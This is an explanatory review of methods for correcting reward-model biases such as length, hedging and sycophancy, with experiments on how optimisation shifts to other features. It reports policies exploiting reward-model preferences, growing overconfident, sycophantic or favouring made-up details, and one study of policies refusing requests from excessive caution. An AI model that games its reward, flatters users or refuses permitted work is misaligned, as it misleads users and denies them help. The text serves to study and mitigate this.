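Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. Just before the final layer, the model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h. To find the part of h that corresponds to wordiness, the researchers average h over the wordy correct answers and over the concise ones, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p. They then remove that direction from the representation of every new answer:

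h′ = h − (p·h)p.

Here p·h measures how far the answer lies along the direction. If the final layer calculates the score as a weighted sum, w·h, the new score is

w·h′ = w·h − (p·h)(w·p).

The correction therefore equals the amount of wordiness in the answer (p·h) multiplied by how much the reward model rewards wordiness (w·p). Suppose p·h is 3 for a long answer and 1 for a short one, and w·p is 0.4. The long answer loses 1.2 points and the short one loses 0.4, which removes a 0.8-point advantage for the long answer. If the reward model penalizes wordiness, w·p is negative and the same formula raises the long answer's score.

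In the mathematics test, this correction narrowed the gap between wordy and ordinary answers without reducing accuracy on the ordinary ones. A similar correction for hedging shifted all five reward models toward hedged wording. They now tended to prefer it when they would have chosen the wrong answer, but still preferred direct wording when they would have chosen the right one. Neither correction significantly reduced accuracy on RewardBench 2.

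The method worked for length, hedging and answer order, but not for sycophancy or sensitivity to a model's style. The researchers suggest that no single direction captures the last two biases, because they are entangled with signs of quality and with each other. Even the direction for wordiness may partly reflect how much an answer explains, since the longer answers could also have explained more.

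### Choosing which preferences to edit

A developer using this method has to choose in advance which bias to remove. *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) automates this choice. It covers seven features: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

They first train a network similar to a sparse autoencoder on differences between chosen and rejected answers, and reserve one of its outputs for each feature. The length output, for example, has to follow differences in word count and to move the right way when a rewrite makes an answer longer or shorter. The researchers then find the direction C in which the reward model's representation varies with that output, and edit the weights of the final layer:

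w′ = w − λ × [(w·C) / (C·C)] × C.

Setting λ to 1 removes the direction completely and has the same effect on scores as the projection that Fein and colleagues use. Liu and colleagues choose a separate λ for each feature. They pick the value that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a fixed amount.

For a new dataset, the program ranks the features by how closely the scores follow them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then combines up to four edits. It has access to the answers in the dataset but not to which ones people preferred.

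One of the three tests, Arena-StyleConflict, consists of 1,000 pairs from the released Arena votes. The researchers kept single-turn English exchanges without code in which the voter picked a clear winner. In each pair, the losing answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and has at least as much Markdown formatting. The other two tests are JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven superficial features, and the part of RM-Bench where style favours the wrong answer. The table shows average accuracy for five reward models.

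| Test | Original | Further training on extra mixed pairs | Further training on rewritten answers | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, style favours the wrong answer | 52.5% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 37.0% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 70.5% | 73.9% |

These are real improvements on difficult pairs, but the Arena test can't distinguish a reward model that ignores length from one that penalizes it. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100%. To tell the two apart, the test would also need pairs in which people preferred the longer answer for good reason.

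Selecting only votes against the usual pattern also concentrates mistakes. If voters prefer the longer answer in 65 of 100 pairs but click on the wrong answer 10% of the time, about 17% of the recorded votes for the shorter answer would be mistakes, compared with 6% of those for the longer one, so perfect accuracy on such a set would be the wrong goal.

### Why pressure can move to another feature

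All these corrections change how a reward model scores answers, but the policy is still trained to maximise the score. Lamparth and colleagues argue that when a correction makes length less rewarding, optimisation can favour features correlated with length more strongly. They call this reward bias substitution.

A simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weight, each measured in standard deviations. In the starting model's answers, length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence, because hedging takes extra words, and +0.5 with quality, because longer answers explain more. Confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If the features follow normal distributions, ideal training changes the average of feature i by

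(w₁ρᵢ₁ + w₂ρᵢ₂ + w₃ρᵢ₃) / β,

where w₁, w₂ and w₃ are the reward model's weights and ρ is the correlation between two features. The table uses β = 1.

| Change in the average answer | Original reward model | After removing the weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.0 | 0 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Quality | +1.5 | +1.0 |

Correcting the reward model's preference for length stops answers from getting longer, but they become more confident and improve less in quality. The reward model gives confidence the same weight as before, but the preference for length had been limiting confidence because confident answers tended to be short.

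Now suppose that longer answers from the starting model tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5 between length and quality. The same correction would then raise the gain in quality from 0.5 to 1.0. An auditor who tested the reward model on one fixed set of answers would get the same results in both cases, because the cases differ in the policy's own answers.

Lamparth and colleagues use such an example to prove that no score calculated only on fixed test answers always shows whether a correction works, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. They classify outcomes by comparing the policy trained with the corrected reward model to the one trained with the original.

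| True quality | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The proof shows that a fixed test can miss a failure, not that failures are common. It assumes that the features are correlated differently in the test set than in the starting model's answers. If the test answers come from the starting model, an auditor can weight them by e^(score/β) to estimate the effect of training, but this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

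The definition of substitution is also broader than the usual meaning of the word, because it counts any change in another unwanted feature, including a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the correction harms quality but makes the second unwanted feature less common, so it doesn't replace one bias with another.

Stylistic traits are correlated in practice, but not always in the same direction. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. If that pattern holds elsewhere, penalising length could encourage sycophancy. But they also cite an experiment in which training a policy to exploit either wordiness or sycophancy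 made it both wordier and more sycophantic, so in that setting a length penalty might reduce sycophancy.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test the argument, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × tokens / 100.

When the penalty strength λ is 8, every extra 100 tokens lowers an answer's score by 8 points. The policies trained for 600 steps with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, using four random seeds for each penalty strength. They were then tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on TriviaQA, where the model must supply its own answer and state its confidence.

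| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

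With the stronger penalty, answers became shorter, as intended, but the model got far more trivia questions wrong and expressed slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty caused no such damage, so the penalty must be responsible. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

The experiment shows a loss of accuracy more clearly than a shift toward confidence. With λ at 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, because accuracy fell 15 points and confidence rose 4. The researchers expect a length penalty to discourage hedging, which this kind of reward model already tends to score lower, but they didn't test whether the reward for confidence caused the change. They cite a separate audit that found the same reward model favours made-up supporting details, which could also lead to wrong answers.

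There also wasn't much lengthening to correct. Without a penalty, training added only 12 tokens to the average answer, although a 256-token limit during training may have kept the increase small. The weaker penalty brought the average length back close to its starting point, and its harmful effects were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. The stronger penalty made answers much shorter than they had been before training, so its harmful effects may come more from forcing the model to be brief than from removing a bias.

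The accuracy of 41% is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%. All runs used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The researchers didn't count refusals, which could lower accuracy without any new false claims.

In DPO experiments by Park and colleagues, a length penalty shortened answers, but in 11 of 12 settings length still explained 19–37% of the variation in the implied scores of the policy's own answers. Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with a length penalty began refusing requests out of excessive caution, but they didn't measure refusals in a policy trained without one.

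### A correction that passed one test and failed another

Huang and colleagues (2025) correct a reward model's scores without changing the model. They fit a smooth curve relating score to length across many answers, then subtract from each answer's score the value that the curve predicts for its length. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. Across all answers to AlpacaEval's prompts, the average absolute correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, so the correction seemed to have worked.

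Best-of-n, however, only compares answers to the same prompt. Suppose scores rise by 1 point per 100 words across a whole dataset, but by only 0.2 points among answers to the same question. The overall trend is steeper because questions that call for long answers also get higher scores. Subtracting that trend leaves a penalty of 0.8 points per 100 words within each question, so the reward model is now biased toward short answers.

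To test the reward models under optimisation, the researchers had a small Llama model write 64 answers to each prompt and used each one to pick the best answer. The table gives the average correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt. It also shows how often an AI judge preferred the corrected model's picks to the original's, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Original correlation | After subtracting the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
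|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The curve left three of the four recent reward models favouring short answers, with a stronger correlation with length than before. The win rate of the selected answers fell below 50% for two of the five reward models and rose above it for two others, always by less than 2 points. On mathematics problems, all four recent models preferred long answers more strongly than before, and the Allen Institute model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

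Removing a direction did better on most measures, although it also lowered the win rate for the Allen Institute model, which already slightly preferred short answers. Three of the researchers, Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, had helped develop the direction-removal method. The researchers also used the curve's standard settings without tuning them for each reward model, as its developers had done.

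These results show that a length correction can fail to remove length bias. The researchers didn't measure confidence, sycophancy or formatting in the selected answers, so the results don't show whether optimisation shifted to another feature.

### How to test a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using every corrected reward model in best-of-n sampling or a short round of reinforcement learning, and comparing the resulting answers with those obtained with the original. Developers should measure at least correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy, using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria. They should repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families, since the same correction can help one policy and harm another.

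Developers should also report the spread of scores before and after the correction. Halving every gap between scores leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but affects training like doubling β. If quality falls, developers can try weaker versions of the correction. If one of these improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If every version makes quality worse, the feature probably carried useful information.

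Ordinary benchmarks still help in choosing between reward models. In one experiment with ten reward models, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy on fixed pairs correlated at 0.75 with results under best-of-n and at 0.61 with results under PPO. With correlations of this size, a correction could easily pass the benchmark and still fail in training.

Few remedies have had the recommended test. Of 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, five show true quality falling in at least one setting. Another 12 report better results after optimisation but don't track enough other features to rule out a side effect. The other 13 don't measure the effect on a policy's quality. None of the 30 measures confidence in the optimised policy's answers. The survey includes Bu and colleagues' work on balancing and two-head training, so although those remedies are known to hurt performance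 on prompts that need long answers, their effect on other styles is unknown.

Liu and colleagues have partly tested BiasReducer. They used GRPO to train one policy with the original reward model and another with the edited one, then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the policies' answers.

| | Before training | Original reward model | Edited reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: average words | 274 | 331 | 285 |
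| Qwen3-4B: quality out of 10 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| Qwen3-4B: sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: average words | 301 | 318 | 291 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: quality out of 10 | 3.85 | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B: sycophancy | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

The edited reward model produced shorter, less sycophantic answers of about the same or better quality. But sycophancy is one of the features BiasReducer can edit, so it may not be an independent check for side effects. The results also don't include stated confidence or accuracy on factual questions, the two measures that got worse under the strong length penalty.
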